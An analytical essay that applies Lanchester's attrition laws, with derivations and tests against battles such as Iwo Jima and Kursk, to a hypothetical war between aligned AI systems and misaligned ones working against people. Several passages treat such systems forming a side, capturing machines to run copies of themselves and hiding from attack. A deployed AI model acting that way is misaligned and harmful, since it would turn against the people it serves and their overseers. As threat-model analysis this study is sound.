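# Lanchester's attrition laws and conflict between AI populations

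## Where Lanchester's laws come from and why they bear on AI

Lanchester's laws are equations that describe attrition, the gradual loss of units on each side through fighting. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published them in 1914 to work out how much an advantage in numbers is worth in battle. Under what later writers call the linear law, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers, so a force twice as large as its enemy is twice as strong. Under the square law, strength is proportional to the square of its numbers, so the same force is four times as strong. Which law applies depends on how the two sides fight.

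The same question arises for conflict between populations of AI systems. Suppose aligned systems, which act for the people they ought to serve, hold 70% of the computing power that can run AI, and misaligned systems, which work against those people in pursuit of other ends, hold the remaining 30%. If each side's numbers are proportional to its computing power and the two sides are otherwise equal, the aligned side's advantage is a little over two to one under the linear law and more than five to one under the square law.

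The difference between those answers affects how safe a mixed population would be. According to *The Polarity Problem*, a draft on worlds with several superintelligent AI systems, humanity may survive even if alignment often fails, as long as a "critical mass" of the systems are aligned. The size of that critical mass depends on how strength grows with numbers. The draft also warns that humans could become civilian casualties of a long, indecisive war among AI systems, so their safety depends on how long the war lasts as well as who wins.

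### Lanchester's question about concentration

Lanchester had been thinking about military aircraft since at least 1897, when he proposed an air-borne torpedo in a patent specification. He also belonged to Britain's Advisory Committee for Aeronautics. From September to December 1914, he wrote a series of articles on aircraft for the journal *Engineering*. *Aircraft in Warfare* (Lanchester, 1916) reprints them under their original dates, with some new material at the end. The equations appear in the article of 2 October 1914, which turns from aircraft to the older question of why a commander gains by concentrating his forces.

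Military writers agreed that a general gains by massing his troops. Lanchester complained that they confused the massing of troops with singleness of purpose, and he wanted to know what massing achieves by itself. His answer depended on the weapons. When men fought with sword and shield, one man ordinarily faced one man. A general could send twice as many soldiers to one part of the field, but as long as the line held, about as many men were striking blows on one side as on the other. With long-range weapons, many men can fire at the same enemy, so every extra man adds to the fire at once, and each man in the smaller force comes under heavier fire than each man in the larger one.

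Lanchester illustrated the contrast with a Blue force of 1,000 that fights 1,000 equally good Red soldiers, but catches them in two halves of 500, one after the other. With swords, Blue gains nothing from the split, because it loses about 500 men against the first half and meets the second on equal terms. With rifles, Blue loses only about 134 men destroying the first half, and a total of 293 destroying the whole Red army.

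Lanchester recognized that firearms do not always have this effect. When soldiers fire at a ridge where they believe the enemy is, without being able to pick out individual men, concentration no longer gives an extra advantage, and strength again grows in proportion to numbers. In one of his examples, a hundred men with machine guns, each with the firepower of sixteen riflemen, face 1,200 riflemen. At long range, with both sides firing at areas, the riflemen lose sixteen men for every machine-gunner they kill, so they lose the fight. If they can get close enough to aim at individual gunners, they win, even if half of them fall on the way.

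Lanchester expected readers to object that morale, leadership and luck make any such calculation absurd. He replied that military authorities and newspapers already compared armies by counting men, which is itself mathematics, only cruder. The same reply applies to AI, because anyone who quotes a side's share of computing power as a measure of its strength has already assumed the linear law.

Sir David Henderson, Britain's Director General of Military Aeronautics, wrote the book's preface and called the square law "a most valuable contribution to the art of war". The Spectator's reviewer (1916) thought it less novel, and wrote that the practice was at least as old as Philip of Macedon.

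### Osipov and the American officers

Lanchester was probably not the first to reach these results. The American naval officer J. V. Chase obtained similar ones with calculus in a 1902 staff paper that stayed secret until 1972. Bradley Fiske, another US Navy officer, used discrete steps instead of continuous time in an essay that won the Naval Institute's prize for 1905. *The Fiske Model of Warfare*, a letter to the journal *Operations Research*, credits him with anticipating the square law by at least ten years.

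In Russia, Osipov (1915) derived the same equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties*, which the military journal *Voenniy Sbornik* published as five articles between June and October. Robert Helmbold and Allan Rehm, who translated the articles into English, could not discover his full first name, his profession or whether he survived the war and the revolution. They believe he worked independently, since he claims priority in his preface and cites no earlier work. The articles came out while the German army was driving the Russians back, and Osipov apologises for any errors, explaining that events were pressing.

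Osipov also ran the earliest known statistical test of the square law, which Lanchester had not tested against data. He listed 38 battles, from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905. The larger force won 28 of them. It suffered fewer casualties than its enemy in 21, more in 14 and the same number in three. He then tried two exponents for converting a side's numbers into its strength, and 3/2 fitted the casualties better than the square law's 2.

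### Models, copies and compute

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on data. Many suitable computers can load the same weights and run the model at once, and each running instance is a copy. Unlike human soldiers, copies of one model all have the same abilities and weaknesses. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train models and run copies. A side's compute share is the fraction of all AI-capable compute that it controls.

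A side with more compute can run more copies of its AI, so compute helps determine the size of each force in Lanchester's laws. But a large model generally needs more compute per copy than a small one, and a copy that reasons at length before acting uses more than one that answers immediately. Two sides with equal compute could therefore field very different numbers of copies. A side with 70% of the compute has 70% of the copies only if both sides run similar models in a similar way.

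A side with a fixed amount of compute can therefore choose between a few strong copies and many weak ones, and Lanchester's treatment of machine guns gives a way to compare them. Under the square law, a gunner with the firepower of sixteen riflemen replaces only four of them, because the enemy concentrates on him the fire it would otherwise spread over four men, and he lasts a quarter as long. Similarly, a copy that is sixteen times as effective as a small one, and just as easy to knock out, is worth four small copies under the square law and sixteen under the linear law. If it needs as much compute as ten small copies, it is the better use of that compute only under the linear law.

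*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "misaligned" for imperfectly aligned systems "whose objectives fail to reflect the intended human constraints". Plenty of systems could meet that description without ever fighting anyone. In a Lanchester model, the misaligned systems must also act as a single side against people and the AI systems that defend them.

Misaligned systems might not form a single force. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that they would compete for power with each other as well as with humans, although they might also cooperate, and that the defence could include AI systems whose behaviour humans had managed to align. MacKay (2005) shows in *Lanchester combat models* that, under the square law, a force's strength falls N-fold if it has to fight in N equal parts, one after another. Three rival groups of misaligned systems with 10% of the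 compute each would then have a third of the strength of a united 30%, if the aligned side could fight them one at a time.

### What counts as a unit and a loss

Lanchester counted men, artillery batteries, capital ships and aircraft. MacKay found that the choice of unit does not by itself affect the outcome. If one counts sections of ten soldiers instead of single soldiers, there are fewer units, but each hits harder and takes longer to destroy. These changes cancel, so the same side wins. The choice matters when soldiers gain an advantage from fighting as a group. For AI, the result is therefore the same whether one counts copies or server racks that run a hundred copies each, unless the copies in a rack help one another or a single attack can stop them all.

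A harder problem is that Lanchester's equations assume the units that fire are also the units that die, so each loss reduces a side's firepower. AI systems act through copies, but the losses may fall on something else, which differs between the cyber, economic and kinetic arenas.

In cyber conflict, where systems attack each other through computer networks, a loss is a machine or an account that its owner no longer controls. The machine usually still works, and an attacking system that takes it over can run copies of itself there, so one side's loss adds to the other side's numbers. The original equations have no term for this kind of capture.

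In economic conflict, each loss is a lost customer. Customers who leave often go to the rival, so here too a loss can be the enemy's gain. The loser's fighting power declines slowly, though, because no copy has to stop running on the day a customer leaves. Instead, lower revenue buys less compute in the following months.

Kinetic conflict uses physical force, and its losses are weapons such as drones or armed vehicles. It comes closest to what Lanchester had in mind, because a wrecked weapon is of no use to either side. But the AI copy that steers a drone may run in a distant data centre and survive the crash. One version of Osipov's 1915 formulas covers a similar case, in which the infantry take all the casualties while the artillery keeps firing at full strength. He estimated from historical battles that one cannon was equivalent to about 100 infantrymen.

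A side's share of compute is also a poor guide to how many weapons it has. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that armed forces increasingly want cheap unmanned systems, often made from commercial parts and guided by fairly simple models, to destroy tanks and ships that cost orders of magnitude more. If that is right, a side with 30% of the compute could easily own most of the drones.

### Existing work on AI and attrition

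Brief searches in October 2026 found no published work that applies Lanchester's laws directly to a fight between aligned and misaligned AI, though a longer search might find some. But analysts have applied the square law to machines that AI may steer. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a study of AI in warfare that uses the law to argue for large numbers of cheap robotic aircraft. The study's example is the Me 262, a German jet fighter of 1945 with roughly a 9-to-1 advantage in lethality over the propeller-driven American P-51. Under the square law, three P-51s for every jet would cancel that advantage.

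Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in a report for the research organisation RAND, list four military competitions that AI could reshape, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding. These two bear on Lanchester's problem because his equations show how large a disadvantage in numbers a given advantage in quality can offset, and because a side that hides well can move a fight away from the square law by preventing its enemy from aiming.

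The closest formal model, from Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023), describes a struggle between two movements of people, one that wants to stop AI from replacing humans and one that wants unchecked deployment. Each movement consists of several parts arranged along a line of battlefields. A victory moves the front one step into the loser's territory, and the struggle ends when one side has no territory left. The chance of winning each battle depends on how strong the opposing parts are, so a movement that splits into many small parts fights every battle at a disadvantage. Park and Tegmark prove that a movement facing a sufficiently strong opponent does best if it unites completely.

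That is close to Lanchester's argument for concentration, and one parameter in the model works somewhat like his exponent. At one setting, the odds in a battle follow the ratio of the two sides' strengths, and at another they follow the square of that ratio. But Park and Tegmark's model has no attrition. A movement that wins a hard-fought battle enters the next one as strong as before, whereas in Lanchester's example Blue enters its second battle with 866 men, and the outcome depends on that number.

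## How the square, linear and ambush laws are derived

Each of Lanchester's laws follows from an assumption about how fast the two sides lose units. Dividing one side's loss rate by the other's removes time, and integrating the result gives a quantity that stays constant during the fight. Its sign shows which side will still have units when the other has none.

The two sides are X and Y, with x and y units at any moment and x0 and y0 at the start. A unit's effectiveness is the rate at which it removes enemy units, a for each X unit and b for each Y unit. Taylor (1980), in *Lanchester-Type Models of Warfare*, sets effectiveness equal to one divided by the average time a unit needs to destroy a target, so a unit that needs 20 minutes on average has an effectiveness of 0.05 per minute.

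### The square law

Suppose that every unit can attack and can find a target at once. Each Y unit then removes X units at the rate b, however many X units there are, and the whole of Y removes them at the rate by. The same holds the other way round:

dx/dt = −by

dy/dt = −ax

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and the minus sign marks a loss. Multiply the first equation by ax and the second by by. Both right-hand sides become −abxy, so ax·dx/dt always equals by·dy/dt. These two expressions are half the rates at which ax² and by² change. The two quantities therefore fall by equal amounts in any period, and the difference between them stays at its starting value:

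ax² − by² = ax0² − by0²

If the right-hand side is positive, X cannot be the side that runs out of units, because with x = 0 the left-hand side could not be positive. X therefore wins a fight to the finish if ax0² is greater than by0². Setting y = 0 gives the number of X units that survive:

x = √(x0² − (b/a)y0²)

Few forces fight to the last unit, but the winner is the same if both sides give up after losing the same fraction of their starting numbers.

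MacKay also gives a version without calculus, in which the sides exchange fire in rounds. If 100 units of X meet 50 equally good units of Y, and each unit destroys a tenth of an enemy unit per round, X loses 5 units and Y loses 10 in the first round, which leaves 95 against 40. The second round leaves 91 against 30.5 and the third 88 against 21.4. X destroys the last of Y in the sixth round, with 84 units left. Y loses a fifth of its units in the first round but two-thirds of the remainder in the fifth, because X's fire is concentrated on fewer and fewer units. The formula gives 86.6 survivors rather than 84, and the two answers converge as the rounds get shorter.

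An extra unit thus both adds to its side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over one more target. Each X unit's risk is b multiplied by y/x, so doubling x halves that risk and also doubles the losses that X inflicts.

Under the square law, a small force needs much better weapons to match a large one. Suppose 1,000 soldiers with rifles face 200 with machine guns, and each machine gun has 25 times the firepower of a rifle. The gunners have five times the total firepower, but the two sides are equally strong under the law, because 1 × 1,000² and 25 × 200² both equal a million. At the start the gunners kill five riflemen for every man they lose, but there are also five riflemen for every gunner. By the time 100 gunners have fallen, so have 500 riflemen, and the ratio is still five to one. If there had been another 100 riflemen at the start, they would have won, with about 458 of the 1,100 surviving.

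Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, object to the common description of such a tie as a stalemate, because the two forces destroy each other. To stop an enemy n times as large and survive, an army needs more than n² times the enemy's effectiveness.

The equations also give the length of the fight, which is

t = ln[(√a·x0 + √b·y0) / (√a·x0 − √b·y0)] / (2√(ab))

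where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose each unit on either side removes one enemy every 20 days on average. Then 100 units need about 11 days to destroy 50, 29 days to destroy 90 and 53 days to destroy 99. The winner has 87 units left in the first case, 44 in the second and 14 in the third. The long, indecisive war that *The Polarity Problem* fears for human bystanders is, under the square law, a war between nearly equal sides.

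MacKay shows that the strength of a force with both strong and weak units is its average effectiveness multiplied by the square of its total number of units, provided that the enemy spreads its fire evenly over them. A common mistake is to convert strong units into weak ones before squaring. In one of his examples, a force has 1,000 soldiers and 20 tanks, each tank with the fighting power of 30 soldiers. Counting this force as 1,600 soldiers and squaring gives a strength of 2,560,000. The correct figure is 1,600 × 1,020, or 1,632,000, because the tanks add 600 to the firepower but only 20 to the number of targets.

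These derivations treat losses as smooth averages, although real losses come one at a time and partly by chance. According to Taylor, the equations still approximate the expected course of a random fight well, except when only a few units take part. The equations also leave out reinforcements, captured units and weapons that arrive in salvos, each of which needs its own model.

### The linear law

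Now suppose that neither side can see its targets, and each fires at random into the area where it believes the enemy to be. The number of X units that a given volume of fire destroys then depends on how densely they stand. If the survivors stay spread over the same ground, the density is proportional to x, so each Y unit removes X units at the rate bx:

dx/dt = −bxy

dy/dt = −axy

When one divides the first equation by the second, xy cancels and leaves dx/dy = b/a. X therefore loses b units for every a units that Y loses, from the beginning of the fight to the end. It follows that ax − by stays constant. X wins if ax0 is greater than by0, and it keeps

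x = x0 − (b/a)y0

units. With equal effectiveness, 100 units that destroy 50 now keep 50 instead of 87. If the 200 machine-gunners and 1,000 riflemen fire blindly at each other, the gunners are five times as strong, and they destroy all the riflemen for the loss of 40 men.

Here a and b mean something slightly different, because the effect of blind fire depends on the size of the area the target occupies as well as on the weapon. MacKay points out that a side's strength is inversely proportional to the area over which the enemy disperses. A force that spreads out over twice the ground gains as much as it would by doubling its numbers. Under the square law it would gain nothing, as long as the enemy could still see every unit.

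Blind fire leads to the square law instead of the linear law if the survivors close up so that the area they occupy shrinks in proportion to their number. Their density then stays the same, so each shot is as likely to hit at the end of the battle as at the beginning.

Aimed fire leads to the linear law when targets are hard to find. Suppose a unit takes 100 minutes to find a lone enemy in an area and two minutes to destroy it. If there are 1,000 enemies in the area, it finds one in about six seconds, so it destroys one about every two minutes. The rate is almost the same with 900 enemies, as in the square law. If only ten are left, the unit needs ten minutes to find one and 12 minutes in total to destroy it, and if only five are left it needs 22. Its rate now falls almost in proportion to the number of targets, as in the linear law. A battle can therefore start under the square law and finish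 under the linear law without any change of weapons or tactics.

One-on-one duels produce the linear law for a different reason. Only as many pairs can fight as there are units on the smaller side, and the spare units on the larger side wait until a comrade falls. Writing min(x, y) for the smaller of the two numbers, the loss rates are

dx/dt = −b·min(x, y)

dy/dt = −a·min(x, y)

The ratio is again b/a, so the winning condition and the number of survivors are the same as for blind fire. Counting deaths gives the same result. If X's fighters win 60% of their duels, X loses four fighters for every six that Y loses, no matter how many are waiting to fight. A force of 100 X fighters is therefore an even match for 150 of Y's.

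MacKay's general rule is that the linear law holds whenever the exchange ratio, one side's loss rate divided by the other's, does not depend on the numbers on either side. Under the square law this ratio equals by/(ax), so it improves for the stronger side as the fight goes on.

A large force can also lose the benefit of the square law when too few of its units can attack at the same time. MacKay considers a small, highly effective force surrounded by so many enemies that its members find targets immediately, while only a few enemies can reach each member. If 100 such units face 1,000 enemies and are each 50 times as effective, the larger force is twice as strong under the square law. In MacKay's model, however, the larger force is down to about 82 units by the time the smaller one has lost half of its own. He warns that the model describes only the early stages, since the crowding disappears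 as the larger force shrinks. In this example, though, the 50 remaining units would easily win the rest of the fight even under the square law.

In the equations, a blind-fire battle never ends, because the losing side becomes harder to hit as it thins out. In practice, it ends when the last unit falls or gives up. A side that is sure to win still has a reason to make its enemy visible if it wants to win quickly.

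### The cost of dividing a force

The survivor formula explains Lanchester's example of a force that catches its enemy in two halves. Under the square law, 100 units that fight 50 equally good ones have √(100² − 50²), or 86.6, left. After fighting another 50, they have √(7,500 − 2,500), or about 71. If the two groups of 50 had fought together, neither side would have had any survivors. Under the linear law, neither side has survivors whether or not the enemy is divided.

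Dividing a force weakens it under the square law because each part contributes only the square of its own size. An army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that arrive one after the other, because 40² + 30² = 50². If the two smaller armies joined before the battle, they would be nearly twice as strong as the larger one.

Dividing a force can also reverse the result of a battle. In MacKay's example, 200 red units face 100 green units, each three times as effective as a red one. Red's strength is 40,000 to green's 30,000, and red wins with 100 units left. If green can fight the reds in two groups of 100, one after the other, green wins with about 58 units left. Fighting the groups in sequence causes the reversal. If both sides split in half and fight two identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in a single battle.

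Under the square law, concentration also reduces the winner's losses. A force of 100 loses about 13 units in destroying 50, while a force of 200 loses only about six. Under the linear law the winner loses 50 units in either case, so a commander already sure of victory gains nothing by sending more.

In the 1950s the American analyst Herbert Weiss worked out what happens when armies fight in small groups. According to Taylor, Weiss assumed that X fights in groups of m units and Y in groups of n. Two groups fight to the finish under the square law, and the survivors then fight a fresh enemy group. Each of X's x0/m groups adds am² to its side's strength, so X's total strength is amx0 and, by the same reasoning, Y's is bny0. If each army forms a single group, m equals x0 and the result is the square law. Groups of one fighter each give the linear law. Between those extremes, doubling the size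 of a side's groups increases its strength as much as doubling the size of its army.

### The ambush law

Weiss's result did not fit well with what was known about guerrillas. Taylor describes a typical case in which regular troops outnumber the guerrillas four to one overall and are twice as effective. According to Weiss's formula, the guerrillas reach parity only if they outnumber the regulars eight to one in each local fight. Yet guerrillas had often won such fights with equal or smaller numbers. The American analyst Seymour Deitchman suspected that ambushes explained these wins, and he published a model of ambushes in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962).

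In an ambush one side is in plain view and the other is under cover. Let X be hidden and Y visible. X can aim, so its units remove Y units at a constant rate. Y can only fire into the area where X seems to be, so its success depends on how many X units are there:

dx/dt = −bxy

dy/dt = −ax

Dividing the first by the second gives dx/dy = by/a, or a·dx = by·dy. Adding up both sides over the course of the fight shows that 2ax − by² stays constant. X wins if 2ax0 is greater than by0², and it keeps

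x = x0 − (b/2a)y0²

units. If Y wins, it keeps √(y0² − (2a/b)x0).

Suppose that 10 hidden units fight 100 visible ones, and a is 1,000 times b. Then 2ax0 is 20,000b and by0² is 10,000b, so the hidden side wins. It loses 10,000/2,000 = 5 of its 10 units.

The ratio compares the rate at which a hidden unit hits visible enemies with the rate at which a visible unit would hit a single target somewhere in the hiding place, so even a ratio of 1,000 implies little about the quality of the fighters. Taylor gives some plausible numbers. An aimed shot kills with a probability of 0.1. A man under cover exposes about one square foot, and two men can easily hide in 1,600 square feet, so a blind shot has one chance in 1,600 of hitting a given man. With equal rates of fire, a/b is then 160, and two men can destroy a force of 25. With four times the area to hide in, they could destroy a force of 50.

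Doubling the visible side quadruples its strength, because the extra units both add fire and absorb some of the enemy's. Doubling the hidden side only doubles its strength, because extra hidden units also give blind fire more to hit. In the example, 10 hidden units can defeat up to 141 visible ones, and 20 can defeat up to 200. With enough units, the visible side can therefore win even if it cannot find its enemy.

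Hiding makes enemy fire less accurate from the start, and less effective still as the hidden side shrinks. The second effect alone doubles the hidden side's strength. Suppose X is hidden, and Y's blind fire starts out as effective as aimed fire but declines in proportion to the number of X's units left. X's strength is then 2ax0² instead of ax0², so Y needs twice the effectiveness, or 41% more units, to reach parity. Being able to aim even part of its fire removes much of this handicap. Y needs only about 23% more effectiveness if it can aim half its fire, and about 65% more if it can aim a tenth.

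That factor of two also depends on how many losses the hidden side will accept. If both sides give up after losing 30% of their numbers, the factor falls to about 1.2, because Y never reaches the stage where targets are scarce.

Panchev and Vitanov solve the ambush equations and find that the fight ends after a finite time if the hidden side wins. If the visible side wins, it approaches complete victory but never reaches it, because hidden units become harder to find as fewer remain. A visible force that is certain to win can therefore spend most of the conflict searching for a small remnant.

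In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, Deitchman concluded that regular forces can beat guerrillas if they choose suitable weapons, countertactics and group sizes. But successful defences had needed many more regulars than guerrillas, and he found those ratios extremely difficult to reduce. Taylor reports that Deitchman also regarded ambushes by the regulars as a powerful tool against guerrillas. Such ambushes would reverse the two sides' roles in the equations.

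The same kind of imbalance arises without hiding when attackers must advance through a narrow passage. If only the leading attacker can fire while every defender can fire at the column, the attackers' strength is 2ax0 and the defenders' is by0². The attackers' strength is proportional to their numbers, rather than to the square, because the rest of the column cannot fire. Ten defenders can then hold off up to 50 equally effective attackers. The attackers' strength has the same form as the hidden side's in the ambush equations, although here they are at a disadvantage.

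### Free exponents and the logarithmic law

Analysts who compare these laws with battle records often leave the exponents open and let the data choose them. MacKay describes a form that the American analyst Jerome Bracken proposed while studying the Ardennes campaign of 1944–45:

dx/dt = −b·x^q·y^p

dy/dt = −a·x^p·y^q

The exponent p measures how strongly a side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers, and q how strongly they depend on its own. Dividing the equations and integrating as before shows that ax^α − by^α stays constant, where α = 1 + p − q. A side's strength is therefore proportional to its numbers raised to the power α. Setting p = 1 and q = 0 gives α = 2, the square law, while p = q = 1 gives α = 1, the linear law. Osipov's preferred value of 3/2 would result, for example, from p = 1 and q = 1/2.

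Only the difference between p and q affects α, so data on who won cannot determine p and q separately. Finding each value requires records of how quickly each side lost its units.

The exponent α also determines how much strength a force loses by splitting up. Splitting a force into N equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by N^(α−1). With an exponent of 3/2, the 100 units that fight two groups of 50 in turn end with about 44 survivors, compared with 71 under the square law and none under the linear law. If α were below 1, splitting up would make a force stronger, and the two groups of 50 would win.

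Bracken's form treats both sides alike, so it cannot represent an ambush. Panchev and Vitanov use a broader form by the American modeller Joshua Epstein, which has four free exponents, two for each side's losses. This lets each side have its own α, such as 1 for the hidden side and 2 for the visible one. Epstein thought the four exponents should lie between 0 and 1, but Panchev and Vitanov see no evidence for that limit and try some cases with exponents of 2. In one of them, the two loss rates are by²x and ax²y. Their ratio is the same as under the square law, so the same side wins with the same number of survivors, but the conflict takes infinitely long to finish.

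The logarithmic law is the case p = 0 and q = 1, in which each side's losses depend on its own numbers and not at all on the enemy's:

dx/dt = −bx

dy/dt = −ay

The general formula breaks down here because α is 0, and any number raised to the power 0 is 1. Integrating directly shows that a·ln x − b·ln y stays constant, which gives the law its name. An equivalent way to write it is

y/y0 = (x/x0)^(a/b)

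Suppose a is twice b. When X has 80% of its units left, Y has 0.8² = 64% left, so X has lost 20% and Y has lost 36%. These percentages would be the same if Y had started with ten times as many units. Neither side ever reaches zero, so an analyst has to define victory another way, such as by which side first loses a given fraction of its force.

Under the logarithmic law, a side's losses do not depend on the number of attackers, possibly because a larger force exposes more targets while the enemy can use only a limited part of its own force. Some losses also have little to do with the enemy. Panchev and Vitanov add epidemics to their models by letting a fixed fraction of each side fall ill per unit of time, and those terms have exactly the form of the logarithmic law. The same relation between x and y also results in another of their cases, where each side's losses depend on the enemy's numbers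 as well as on the square of its own. A good fit to the logarithmic law would therefore not be enough to tell whether the enemy's numbers affected the pace of the losses.

### Which conditions lead to which law

The table shows the conditions under which each law applies. "Hard to find" includes blind fire into a fixed area.

| Can all units attack? | Are targets easy to find? | Is one side hidden? | Law | X wins if | X's survivors |
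|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, for both sides | No | Square | ax0² > by0² | √(x0² − (b/a)y0²) |
| Yes | No, for either side | No, both are hard to find | Linear | ax0 > by0 | x0 − (b/a)y0 |
| No, they fight one-on-one | Yes, for both sides | No | Linear | ax0 > by0 | x0 − (b/a)y0 |
| Yes | Only for X | Yes, X is hidden | Ambush | 2ax0 > by0² | x0 − (b/2a)y0² |
| Only within small groups of m and n units | Yes, for both sides | No | Between linear and square | amx0 > bny0 | Depends on the order of the fights |
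| Extra attackers add nothing | Easier when there are more of them | No | Logarithmic | No fight to the finish | Neither side reaches zero |

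## Which law fits recorded land battles

An analyst cannot tell which law a battle followed from only the numbers of soldiers at its start and end, because any of the laws can be made to fit by choosing suitable effectiveness values. A test needs both sides' strength and losses for each day of fighting, and a force ratio that changes. X's exchange ratio is by/(ax) under the square law, b/a under the linear law and bx/(ay) under the logarithmic law. If X outnumbers Y two to one every day, all three expressions stay constant, so the exchange ratio cannot be used to distinguish the laws.

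Few records meet these requirements. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes rapid growth in theory but relatively little testing. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, count more than 700 theoretical developments of the equations but no successful validation for complex land battles.

Most tests report R², the share of the variation in the record that a model accounts for. A perfect fit scores 1. Under the usual definition, a model that does no better than predicting the average for every day scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

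### Iwo Jima

The best-known successful fit is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima. About 54,000 Americans landed on the island in February 1945, and another 19,000 joined them within a week. They fought a Japanese garrison of 21,500 for five weeks, until almost none of the defenders remained.

Engel had daily casualty figures for the Americans. For the Japanese, he had only the starting strength, and he assumed that it fell to zero. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths and found that each American removed 0.0106 Japanese soldiers per day. He used that value in the square law to estimate Japanese strength on each day. From those estimates and the American losses, he calculated that each Japanese soldier removed 0.0544 Americans per day. He then plotted the predicted American strength against the actual strength and judged by eye that they agreed.

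In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, Stymfal (2022) repeated Engel's analysis with a computer and found that Engel's own fit had an R² of 0.9937. The best possible square-law fit had an R² of 0.9944, compared with 0.9414 for the logarithmic law and 0.9027 for the linear law. When he let the exponents p and q vary, the best values were 1.05 and 0, so a force's strength grew in proportion to its numbers raised to the power 2.05. In *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, Samz (1972) had revised the data and still found a close fit.

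These scores are weaker evidence than they look. Stymfal's R² compares real and predicted American strengths, but the largest changes in strength came from reinforcements, which he fed into every model. His program also calculates R² as the squared correlation between the two, so it does not penalise a curve that is too high or too low throughout. On his figures, a model that assumes 580 American casualties a day, regardless of the size of either force, would score about 0.91, slightly better than the linear law.

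The missing Japanese figures cause a bigger problem, because a model only has to match the American side to score well. Stymfal's logarithmic fit scores 0.94 even though it has the garrison losing 52% of its remaining men every day, which would leave about 130 after a week. The real garrison held out for another month. For the same reason, a wide range of exponents scored above 0.99, and Stymfal expects that daily Japanese figures would change the results drastically.

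The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective each side's soldiers were. Under the square law, a Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker. Under the linear law, the two were almost equally effective, because each side lost roughly 21,000 men. With Engel's square-law values, the first 54,000 Americans were only 23% stronger than the garrison, and reinforcements raised their advantage to more than two to one.

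The Japanese fought mainly from caves and concrete positions, so the ambush law is also plausible. Under both the ambush law and the square law, the rate of American losses is proportional to the number of Japanese. The laws differ in how fast the garrison shrinks, but nobody recorded Japanese losses day by day.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, cite Stymfal's scores but apply a harder test. They predict each day from the days before it and calculate R² from daily losses instead of total strength. The square law scores 0.93 using all previous days, 0.74 using the last two and 0.57 using the last three. It therefore has some predictive value at Iwo Jima, but much less than one would expect from a score of 0.99.

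Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle. Stymfal points out that the Japanese defended throughout and fought to the death, and that the style of fighting hardly changed. Those conditions are close to the ones Lanchester assumed, so a good fit there is weak evidence that his laws fit battles in which the sides manoeuvre, take turns attacking or withdraw.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two later databases give daily figures for both sides. One covers the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45, and the other covers the July 1943 battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) dates the databases to 1989 and 1996.

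In 1995 Bracken analysed days 2 to 11 of the Ardennes campaign. He fitted the two effectiveness values, the exponents p and q, and a fifth parameter he added to account for which side was attacking. He concluded that the linear law fitted best and that the attacker had an advantage. In the same year Dean Hartley fitted all 32 days without the attack parameter and found support for a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws.

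Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also used data from the whole campaign and added air sorties. Neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Stymfal gives Fricker's best exponents as p = 0 and q = 3. Read literally, these values mean that doubling a side's numbers would multiply its losses by eight, whatever the size of the enemy. By the formula α = 1 + p − q, the exponent of strength would be −2, so extra troops would be a handicap. According to Pincombe and colleagues, Fricker interpreted the result more mildly, as support for the logarithmic law, and inferred that enemy numbers made little difference within the range the campaign covered.

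*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) compared the two battles, following Turkes's 2000 thesis on Kursk. It measured strength either by counting soldiers or by a weighted sum of soldiers, armoured personnel carriers, tanks and artillery. In another 2004 study, Lucas and Dinges counted only the forces fighting at Kursk each day and divided the battle into four phases. For the Germans, these were an attack on prepared defences, an attack on hasty defences, a defence against counterattack and a withdrawal. Pincombe and colleagues give the following R² values for both studies.

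| Study | Battle and measure of strength | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Turkes | Ardennes, soldiers only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Lucas and Turkes | Ardennes, weighted total | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Lucas and Turkes | Kursk, either measure | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Lucas and Dinges | Kursk, forces fighting that day | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |
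| Lucas and Dinges | Kursk, same forces, four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

Leaving out the inactive units raised the scores and put the linear law ahead, but dividing the battle into phases erased its lead. Lucas and Dinges also tried a model that ignores force sizes and predicts the average losses for each phase. It scored 0.8 too. Knowing whether the Germans were attacking prepared defences or withdrawing was as useful for predicting losses as knowing how many soldiers each side had.

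Pincombe and colleagues tested the laws against the exchange ratio at Kursk, the number of soldiers the Soviets lost for each German loss. The square law predicts a lower ratio on days when the Soviets had a larger numerical advantage, while the linear law predicts that the ratio does not depend on numbers. The daily ratio rose with the Soviet advantage (correlation 0.70), as the logarithmic law predicts.

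The amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired at Kursk had almost nothing to do with how many German soldiers were in the battle, which may explain why enemy numbers seemed to matter so little. Yet Soviet losses closely followed the product of German ammunition and Soviet numbers, with a correlation of 0.89. This is the linear law for unaimed fire, with bullets counted instead of soldiers. Lanchester's laws may therefore have failed at Kursk mainly because they assume that twice as many soldiers produce twice as much fire. The equivalent question for AI is whether twice as many copies launch twice as many attacks.

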